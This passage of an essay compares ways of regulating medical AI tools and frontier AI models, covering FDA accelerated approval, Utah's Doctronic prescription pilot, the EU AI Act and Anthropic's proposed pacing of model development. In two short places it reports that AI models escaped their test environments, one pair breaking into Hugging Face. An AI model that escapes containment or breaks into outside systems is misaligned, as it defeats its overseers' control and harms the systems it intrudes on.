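Laboratory tests are the clearest American example. After Congress gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1976, the agency held that tests designed and used within a single laboratory were devices, but it mostly chose not to enforce the rules for them. Laboratories came to offer many thousands of these tests. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase in enforcement over four years. The laboratories' trade groups sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down, holding that such tests are services, not devices. The judge relied on the wording of the law, not on the decades of inaction, but those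 decades had given the laboratories a large business to defend.

Patients rarely campaign against enforcing a rule, because most don't know it exists. The pressure comes from firms that know about the rule. Whoop, for instance, kept its blood pressure feature on sale after the FDA's warning letter, and the agency's 2026 wellness guidance then allowed products like it. A regulator with more urgent work can also leave a rule unenforced without any pressure, and most of these policies may begin this way.

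### Legislative override

Legislators can end a dispute at once by taking the decision away from the regulator. Congress did this with the seat-belt interlock and with saccharin, which it barred regulators from banning. Voters' anger contributed heavily to both decisions, but an override doesn't need a popular majority, as Uber's dispute with Austin, Texas, showed.

Austin had decided to require fingerprint checks for Uber and Lyft drivers. The two companies forced a public vote in May 2016 on replacing the city's rules with lighter ones and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. They had every advantage that Pollman and Barry describe, including many satisfied customers. About 56% of voters still rejected the proposal, and both companies left the city within days.

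A year later, the Texas legislature passed a law that gave the state the power to regulate such services and cancelled Austin's rules. The state law required background checks but not fingerprints, and both companies came back. Austin's residents had used the service heavily but had voted to keep the safety rule.

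## Can people be let in early without giving up the evidence?

Regulators can let people use a product early and require the firm to finish collecting the evidence while it is on sale. This approach has given some patients good drugs years sooner, but it has also kept failed drugs on the market, because withdrawing a product is harder than refusing one. AI schemes are too new to have such a record, though their rules already differ on the points that caused trouble with drugs.

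### Thirty years of accelerated approval

The FDA introduced accelerated approval for HIV drugs, but now uses it mostly for cancer drugs. For these, the early evidence is usually the share of patients whose tumours shrink. In *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025) followed 167 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022, counting each use of a drug separately.

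By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them (61%) to regular approval. Another 31 (19%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still provisional. Of the withdrawals, 12 were for lack of benefit, 10 were over concerns about safety or effectiveness, and 9 were because confirming evidence was never provided.

Conversion doesn't always mean that a drug helps people live longer. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) reports that the confirmatory trials for more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogate measures again. The paper estimates that, among about 179,000 patients who had early access in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, about 17% received drugs for uses that were later withdrawn and 45% received drugs that lengthened life.

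Early access added about 76,000 years of life, an average of roughly five months per patient, but three of the 90 approved uses accounted for 68% of the gain. Medicare paid an extra $263,000 for each year gained. These are estimates from a model that slightly favoured the drugs, because when a prescription could have been for several uses, the researchers assigned it to one with a survival benefit.

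Refusing every doubtful drug might also have delayed the three that did most of the good. But the FDA could have chosen better, since Tibau and colleagues found that the odds of withdrawal were more than four times as high for drugs whose first trials had shown little benefit.

### Makena and the 2022 reform

Makena, a hormone injection meant to prevent premature birth, is a well-known case of slow withdrawal. The FDA approved it in February 2011 after a trial of 463 women. In the confirmatory trial, it neither prevented premature births nor helped the babies, and in 2019 the FDA's advisers voted 9–7 in favor of taking it off the market. The lack of any other approved drug for the purpose helps explain the narrow vote.

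The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the company asked for a hearing, held in October 2022, as The Hospitalist reported. The final decision came in April 2023, about four years after the drug failed its trial. By then, more than 310,000 women had received it, at $855 per weekly injection, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*. RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* notes that the FDA has largely relied on companies to withdraw failed drugs voluntarily. A company that resists can therefore gain years of sales.

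Some companies had not enrolled a single patient in their confirmatory trials more than a year after approval, according to Crowell's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a trial be under way before it approves the drug. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and a completion date, and companies must report progress about every 180 days, RAPS explains. If a company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw approval. The reform came too late for Makena because the FDA had already started withdrawal proceedings under the old rules.

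Starting the confirmatory trial before approval is probably the most useful of these changes. Among the cancer drugs that were eventually withdrawn, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years if not. Recruiting patients is also easier before they can get the drug from their own doctor.

A slow confirmatory trial can be a warning sign about a drug's benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a study of 102 accelerated approvals converted to full approval, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their confirmatory trials soonest. In June 2026 the FDA proposed to prefer direct measures of patients' health over surrogates where feasible. Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), interprets this as a possible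 shift on accelerated approval.

### Germany's trial year for health apps

Germany gives health apps much less time. Since 2020, doctors there have been able to prescribe apps at the public insurers' expense if the federal drugs and devices institute, BfArM, has listed them. The apps must already have a CE mark, which allows them to be sold, so the listing only affects whether insurers pay. A maker that can't yet prove a benefit can apply for a provisional listing with a plan for a study. It then has 12 months to produce the evidence, and BfArM can extend this by up to another 12.

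By mid-2024, BfArM had admitted about 64 apps. About 35 had a permanent listing, about 20 were still provisional and about eight had been removed. The insurers complain that they are paying for unproven products, and by their count only 12 of the 68 apps admitted by the end of 2024 had proved a benefit at the start. But the scheme is largely meant to admit apps before they have proved a benefit. The insurers' complaint about prices is stronger, because makers can largely set their own price for the first year, even without that proof.

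The German scheme differs from accelerated approval mainly in what happens when nobody acts. A drug stays on sale until the FDA has made the case for removing it, whereas a German app loses its provisional listing unless its maker proves a benefit in time. A drawback of the short deadline is that it favours apps whose effects appear within months, such as one for low mood, over those meant to prevent heart attacks.

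### TEMPO

The FDA is trying a similar approach for digital devices that help people with chronic illness. Its TEMPO pilot is connected to ACCESS, a new Medicare payment model for managing chronic conditions. The steps below come from the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*.

1. The maker sends a statement of interest that names the device, its proposed use and the rules it wants the FDA not to enforce.
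2. The FDA asks selected makers for safety data, reasons to expect a benefit, performance goals, and a plan for collecting real-world data, which come from ordinary care instead of a trial.
3. If the FDA accepts the device, it uses enforcement discretion and lets the maker supply it without the usual authorisation.
4. Clinicians use the device with ACCESS patients, and the maker reports on injuries, new risks and progress, for example every six months.
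5. The maker applies for ordinary authorisation, using the data it has collected.

The FDA accepts only US-based makers into the pilot, and their devices must pose no serious risk and support care supervised by a clinician. It plans to take up to about ten makers in each of four areas: early heart and metabolic risk, established heart, kidney and metabolic disease, chronic pain, and depression or anxiety. Makers can't use the pilot to offer their devices for the same purpose outside ACCESS.

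By September 2026 the FDA had provisionally accepted four devices, including one from Limbic, which makes AI software for mental health care. Depression often eases without treatment, as it did for people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial. The FDA asks makers of TEMPO devices for performance goals and a statistical plan but doesn't require a comparison group, so a device that did nothing could meet a modest goal for improvement. Because Medicare will measure outcomes across ACCESS, the FDA could ask for a comparison with similar patients whose clinics don't use the device.

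The rules the FDA may choose not to enforce include those on informed consent and ethics review in research, so patients could end up supplying the evidence for a product without the protections of a trial. The FDA also sets no common deadline for the final application. It expects makers to apply and will discuss a timeline with each, an approach closer to the old practice on cancer drugs than to Germany's fixed period.

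### The August 2026 discussion paper

TEMPO covers a few dozen devices at most. In its discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA considers how it might review a much larger group. It uses a grid with two measures of risk: what the software does and how bad a wrong output could be. The simplified version below uses invented examples and leaves out the intermediate steps on the FDA's axes.

| | A wrong output would do little harm | A wrong output could do grave harm |
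|---|---|---|
| **Software gives information** | Explains how colds spread | Explains what chest pain can mean |
| **Software directs or acts** | Schedules stretching exercises | Sets an insulin dose |

The FDA suggests that makers could have to provide more evidence as the risk rises. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Issues Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes how a maker might first put the software through a competency assessment before sale and then provide clinical confirmation, which is evidence that the software works in actual care. The Oxford trial supports requiring both, because its chatbots did well when tested alone but didn't help the people who used them.

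After release, the maker would monitor the product and manage changes to it. This is difficult when another company owns the underlying model and can update it. The FDA asks whether contracts or technical controls could address this problem. It also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and device makers could then refer to it in their applications.

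The FDA has asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for strong monitoring afterwards. Its existing guidance already allows something similar for some devices, but *Regulating a Moving Target*, by lawyers at the FDA Law Blog, says the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in practice. Covington says the FDA hasn't explained how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. Without those details, a firm can't tell what it would gain by promising more monitoring.

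*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reported that patients, health care providers and device companies had filed hundreds of comments by the time the consultation closed on 19 October. According to MedTech Dive, companies most want to know how the FDA will judge safety and effectiveness, and how they should ensure that a device keeps working over time. The FDA would have to settle both questions before it could accept evidence gathered after release in place of evidence gathered before it.

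### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah allowed Doctronic, a company with a popular health chatbot, to start using AI to renew prescriptions, which only licensed professionals could lawfully do before. It did this through a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator waives some rules for named firms, for a limited time and under supervision. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its professional conduct laws against the company as long as it kept to a contract.

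A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and then approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs, excludes controlled substances, and can't start a new treatment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

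| Phase | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

The company reports to the state each month. The contract lasts 12 months and can be extended once by up to a year, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. Injured patients keep their right to sue.

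In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. So in about 6% of all cases, the AI would have renewed a prescription when the doctor wanted more information. A second doctor usually disagreed with the first doctor's request, so some of that 6% reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

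The reviewing doctors worked with Doctronic and judged the information that the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem the AI had never asked about. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported in August that the state had since started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, which suggests that fewer than 250 patients had completed it. By contrast, Doctronic told the state that its general chatbot served tens of thousands of people a day.

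Numbers this small can't rule out rare harms. If none of *n* patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 250 patients, that is 1.2%. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status update from about three months in, reports no serious incidents, but doctors were still approving every renewal. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had planned most of those measurements for later phases.

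### The dispute with Utah's doctors

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it, and in April it asked for the pilot to be suspended. The American College of Physicians objected that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists and none was a doctor. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and they did not suspend the pilot.

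The state's next step, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), was more responsive. Officials acknowledged that a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's renewals are for. They still chose not to require the record, because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and might lose access. They also argued that pharmacists and telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions with no more information than Doctronic has. The comparison with pharmacists is weak, because in Utah they can give only an emergency refill of 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, while Doctronic can issue repeated renewals.

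Officials also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and adding checks for blood thinners. They wanted Doctronic to delete a term under which it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and to stop applying a damages cap that could be as low as $200. In later slides for the medical board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*), they reported that one drug was off the list and asked for help judging about 40 new proposals. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by 9 October the state's pilots also included Legion, Nolla and August AI.

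The state was thus adding pilots before it had good evidence from the first. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after approval with less scrutiny than the original received. Accounts of phase two already differ. The contract requires doctors to check all of the next 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare describes the company as sampling 10% of cases.

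### Legal services in Utah and England

Utah's Supreme Court opened a separate sandbox for legal services in 2020. It lets approved firms offer legal help in ways that the usual rules forbid, for example through software or under owners who aren't lawyers. The firms report regularly, and the sandbox's office looks for three kinds of harm: clients getting a wrong or unsuitable result, failing to use their rights because of bad advice, or buying a service they didn't need.

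The office has recorded roughly one complaint of harm for every several thousand services. This suggests that obvious failures are rare, but clients don't complain about bad advice they can't recognize. Many participating firms also employ lawyers, so the complaint rate is weak evidence about how software performs alone. The office could measure that by having independent lawyers grade a random sample of the advice.

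In 2025 England's Solicitors Regulation Authority used its ordinary authorisation process to approve Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. The system drafts letters and court documents, but the client must approve each step. It doesn't propose case law, where invented citations are a known risk. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

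Garfield's clients therefore have someone to sue, which a ChatGPT user with a bad contract may not. Authorising a firm and its solicitors doesn't measure how often its software is right, though the regulator said it would monitor the firm closely. It would be useful to know how many of the claims fail, and how many debtors pay money they don't owe because a letter frightened them.

### How quickly can a regulator take a product back?

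Early release makes sense only if someone can spot a bad product and remove it quickly. We can estimate how quickly with the invented example from the discussion of review costs, in which a product had a 0.3 chance of being unsafe (q), an unsafe product cost each user $50 a month (H), and a safe one was worth $10 a month to each user (B). Suppose a review takes six months and always reaches the right answer.

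Releasing the product at once gains each user an expected $42 over those six months (0.7 × $10 × 6). It also loses an expected $15 (0.3 × $50) for every month that an unsafe product would stay on sale. Early release is therefore better only if the regulator would remove an unsafe product within 2.8 months. In general, the limit is:

T = (1 − q)BR ÷ (qH)

T is the longest acceptable time to removal, and R is the length of the review, both in months. A safer or more beneficial product allows a longer T. A drug for a fatal disease with no other treatment can justify years of uncertainty, which is why accelerated approval began with such drugs. A tool that renews blood pressure prescriptions benefits most patients much less, so its regulator needs to be able to remove it sooner.

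The schemes differ most in how removal starts.

| Scheme | Who collects most of the data | What ends early access |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | The drug company | Voluntary withdrawal, or an FDA decision after a formal process |
| German app listing | The app's maker | Failure to prove a benefit in 12 to 24 months |
| TEMPO | The device's maker | No common deadline |
| Doctronic | Doctronic, with an independent review added later | Either side's decision, at any time |
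| Utah's legal sandbox | The participating firms | A decision by the court or its office |
| Garfield | The firm, under the regulator's monitoring | Ordinary disciplinary action |

In every scheme, the firm being examined collects most of the evidence and has reasons to present it favourably. Independent checks help, but a medical AI company also lacks much of the relevant data. It can see the conversation in which its software told a patient not to worry, but not the hospital record of her stroke a week later. Medicare and state health agencies could link the two. A scheme with few places could also choose patients for early access by lottery and compare them with those who missed out. The makers of stavudine similarly used random assignment to compare two doses of their HIV drug.

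A trigger for stopping a product works better if the regulator sets it before anyone depends on the product. Utah can stop Doctronic for any reason, but the contract doesn't name a level of disagreement or injury at which the state must do so. Officials would have to decide in the middle of a dispute, while the company pointed to satisfied patients. Germany's deadline spares its regulator, BfArM, some of that pressure.

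A service is also harder to withdraw when it has more users. When OpenAI withdrew a chatbot model, GPT-4o, in August 2025, user protests led the company to restore it within days. Doctronic's pilot would probably be easier to end, since it has few patients and they can ask a doctor for their next refill. But a pilot small enough to stop easily is often too small to detect a rare harm. To show that serious injuries affect fewer than one in 10,000 patients, the state would need about 30,000 patients without a single case, and by then those patients would be used to getting their pills without an appointment.

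## Do the same pressures act on review of general-purpose AI models?

The same pressures exist, but less of the pressure comes from users. People have protested when a company took away a model they were using, whereas few campaign for a model that isn't out yet. The push to release new models quickly comes mainly from the companies that make them, their investors, and governments that want to stay ahead of other countries. Neither the European Union nor the United States makes developers get approval before they release a general-purpose model. (China has required a security assessment for public chatbots since 2023, but it is largely concerned with political content.)

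### Why review the model itself?

When OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, people can ask it about chest pain, an eviction notice or a computer virus that same day. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in its "DevDay 2026 Recap" of September 2026. Rules for specific uses come much later. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the first state laws on therapy chatbots followed in 2025, and the FDA was still asking for comments on generative devices in October 2026. A reviewer of the model could act before any of those uses began. This review would also help firms that build products on the model, since they may know little about how its developer trained it.

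Model review would not replace checks on particular uses, though, because the people who propose it are mostly worried about other dangers. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights as the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address in Europe. "Harmful manipulation" might cover a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user, but nothing on the list requires correct advice about asthma, so a model could pass such a review and still advise a patient who needs an ambulance to stay home.

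### Who can delay a release?

The EU has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which had applied for a year without enforcement. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that the office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

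Stan (2026) also writes, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, that the Commission can evaluate models before release. It doesn't have to, however, and developers don't have to wait for the result. The AI Office can therefore stop a model that worries it, but a model that nobody has examined can still go on sale. The office may not examine many, since its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan. In July, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

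Review of AI models before release is voluntary in the United States. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 under which companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to the consulting firm EY, the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and industry worried about its effect on innovation.

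On 29 September President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). In December the White House said the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor"). Only the company can decide to delay a release, though an auditor may advise it to.

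Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed something closer to drug review. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law on the most advanced models. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine each model and could block its release, or even its training, according to a summary in the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Evaluators would also work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.

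The best-known part of the plan is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). Amodei proposes the wait because he fears that models which improve their successors could advance too fast for people to control. The company could still sell the new model to the public from the first day.

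| Arrangement | Legal force | Can it delay a public release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding | Yes, but only if the AI Office intervenes |
| US government testing before release | Voluntary | Only if the company chooses to wait |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Only if the company chooses to wait |
| Amodei's outside testing | Proposal | Yes, the tester could block it |
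| Amodei's 60–90 day wait | Proposal | Not directly, though it could slow the next model |

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for careless harm even when they have complied with the law, in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). His position is the opposite of the 2018 Right to Try Act, which removed both review and most lawsuits. Support in Congress is uncertain, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

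### What a company gives up by waiting

Anthropic has applied a small version of the plan to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new leading model for research on making later models more capable, though its safety staff may use the model immediately. It postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January, and it separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the training delay and the release pause as one event. The pause delayed some launches, so a company can hold a model back without a law requiring it.

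A company that waits alone bears the whole burden of the delay while its rivals carry on. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin adds that, one day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models.

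A Reuters report in The Straits Times presents the difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure. That is likely, although Anthropic's first 14-day period was also an experiment, and Amodei says the period may get longer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days so short that it barely counts as slowing down.

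*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for less than a month, were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors would tolerate, especially since the delay mostly affects a product nobody had been promised.

### Subscribers who sued over a slowdown

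Users have sued over a possible delay at least once. Amodei first called for slowing AI development in an essay on 12 September 2026. According to Parekh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in "Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown".

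The subscribers have to prove that there was an agreement. Several chief executives endorsing an essay on the same day is consistent with an agreement, but each could also have separately liked the idea or wanted good publicity. American law also generally protects competitors who jointly ask the government for a rule, even a rule that would limit competition between them.

The suit is weak evidence that the public wants faster releases. A few people and a willing law firm are enough to bring such a case, whereas in the polls described earlier, large majorities supported safety rules even if they slowed development. The suit could still have a large practical effect, because it makes a voluntary slowdown legally risky. Companies that follow a law are not conspiring, so those that want to slow down now have another reason to ask Congress to require it. Amodei had already asked the government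 for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model. Many users complained that the new model was cold, and some described the change as the loss of a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it returned within days.

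OpenAI withdrew the model because it wanted a simpler product, with one new model that did better on most tests, not for safety reasons or on a regulator's orders. The reaction is still the best available evidence of how people would respond to a safety recall, because users objected to losing the model and would have lost it just the same if a regulator had been responsible. Some of the qualities they missed might also have troubled a safety reviewer. In April 2025 OpenAI had reversed an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too eager to please, and the Raine family's lawsuit concerns conversations with GPT-4o.

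OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company didn't reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, though that was probably several hundred thousand people, since more than 800 million used ChatGPT each week. Most other users had had six months to get used to newer models, which OpenAI had made warmer in that time.

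The second attempt succeeded because people had a substitute they liked, which is much the same reason Americans accepted the cyclamate ban. A regulator who found a serious danger in a popular model couldn't give users six months to find a substitute. OpenAI's first attempt, which lasted only days, is therefore the closer guide to an urgent recall.

### Why Europe postponed its high-risk duties

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses borrowers. They also cover AI inside products that already need a safety check, which in the 2024 text included many medical devices. Makers have to assess these systems before putting them on the market. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. Amendments called the AI Omnibus delayed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027,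 and the second by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Citizens did not ask for the changes the Commission proposed to its digital laws in November 2025, and more than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions had already objected by then. Ordinary chatbot users would have noticed little difference, because the high-risk categories depend largely, as in medical device law, on the purpose a maker declares.

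In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European firms, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed the postponement about four months later.

There was also a real technical problem, because Europe's standards bodies had missed their deadline for the detailed standards that would tell a maker how to comply. National governments were late too. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission their single point of contact for market surveillance, though the deadline had been August 2025. A company could have complied without official standards, but it would have had to guess what an inspector would accept.

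The rules for general-purpose models help to separate the effect of lobbying from that of missing standards. The companies' letter had asked for a pause on these rules too, but they began on time, and so did their enforcement a year later. By then the Commission had a code of practice that set out what developers should do, and its own AI Office would enforce the rules without having to wait for 27 governments. This suggests that lobbying succeeded where missing standards gave lawmakers a respectable reason to agree. The two causes overlap, because industry supplies many of the experts who write the standards.

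### The two versions of Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Anthropic has kept to the limit so far by not opening Mythos 5.2 to everybody, but there is less than a month of evidence. The limit also depends on Anthropic's misuse classifiers, the programs that recognise dangerous requests to Fable, because both versions have the knowledge to answer them. Amodei has admitted that these classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

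There has been little public pressure against this limit because most people want help with work, homework or a rash, and Fable provides it. A few biology students and amateur security researchers will run into refusals, but professionals have a lawful way to get the stronger version. The limit also doesn't take away anything people were already using. Review of medical chatbots has none of these advantages, because the advice a regulator would want to check is the same advice that millions of people want.

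Competition threatens the limit more than users do. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best downloadable models trail closed ones by 6-7 months in cyber skills ("Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber"). If that gap persists, models with roughly Mythos's current cyber skills will be available to download by about the middle of 2027, and anyone with the expertise can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model.

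A six-month limit is still useful in cybersecurity because defenders can use the time. According to Parekh, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. Such a limit is less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown pathogen in six months.

### Would review of models hold better?

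There are good reasons to expect review of new models to withstand popular demand better than review of medical chatbots does. Of the four explanations compared earlier, prior use best predicted whether a rule would hold, and nobody outside the company has used an unreleased model. The company's users also keep the current model while they wait, so a delay of a few months does them little harm. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the strongest models, so a regulator can easily find those companies.

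The harm would also fall largely on other people. A patient whose hospital shuts down after a cyberattack didn't choose that risk, so Flanigan's self-determination argument about drugs doesn't apply. In the earlier comparison, though, harm to others did little to predict whether a rule held.

Public opinion may even favour stricter rules. CyberScoop describes November's midterm elections as partly a voter backlash against AI, after a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments. In a letter cited in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

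The main reason for doubt is that the leading developers are not far ahead. Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) puts the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on sale. A 90-day review would use up roughly that lead. If the review ran longer, the regulator would be holding back a model while the public could download a similar one, and the share of people getting around the review would rise every week. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, a larger figure that may partly reflect unreleased models.

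Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, since Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. This is plausible for developers that train on American models' output, but they could still make advances of their own. The risk of losing the lead is also smaller if a review looks only for the most dangerous abilities, since the lead of six or seven months in cybersecurity leaves more time than the three-month lead overall.

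Rivalry between countries also gives companies an argument that saccharin's makers never had. A legislator who hears that a delay will help China may worry about more than her constituents' convenience. Amodei makes a version of this argument against a full pause when he says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The shelved draft of the June order suggests that worries about competition can weaken a rule before anyone has signed it, when the public has no chance to take either side.

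The number of users matters most after release. If a regulator withdrew a model with a billion users, each of them would lose something, as GPT-4o's admirers did when OpenAI withdrew it. A reviewer who approved a dangerous model by mistake might therefore be unable to reverse the decision. Under Carpenter's theory, that is a reason to wait for more evidence, but having so many users also increases the political reward for approving early.

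Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that reviewers would resist this pressure. Under the scheme he criticises, a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model is safe. Westover thinks nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He argues that auditors would therefore have to rely on judgement, companies would press them to approve, and dangerous models would be released with their approval.

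He is probably right about auditors who depend on the companies for work, as those under the White House accord may. A public reviewer who could refuse approval until she was satisfied would be in a stronger position. Frances Kelsey had no proof that thalidomide was dangerous, but she held it back for more than a year by insisting that Merrell's evidence was incomplete. However, she did not have to worry, as a reviewer of AI models might, that a rival country would soon offer Americans a similar product online.
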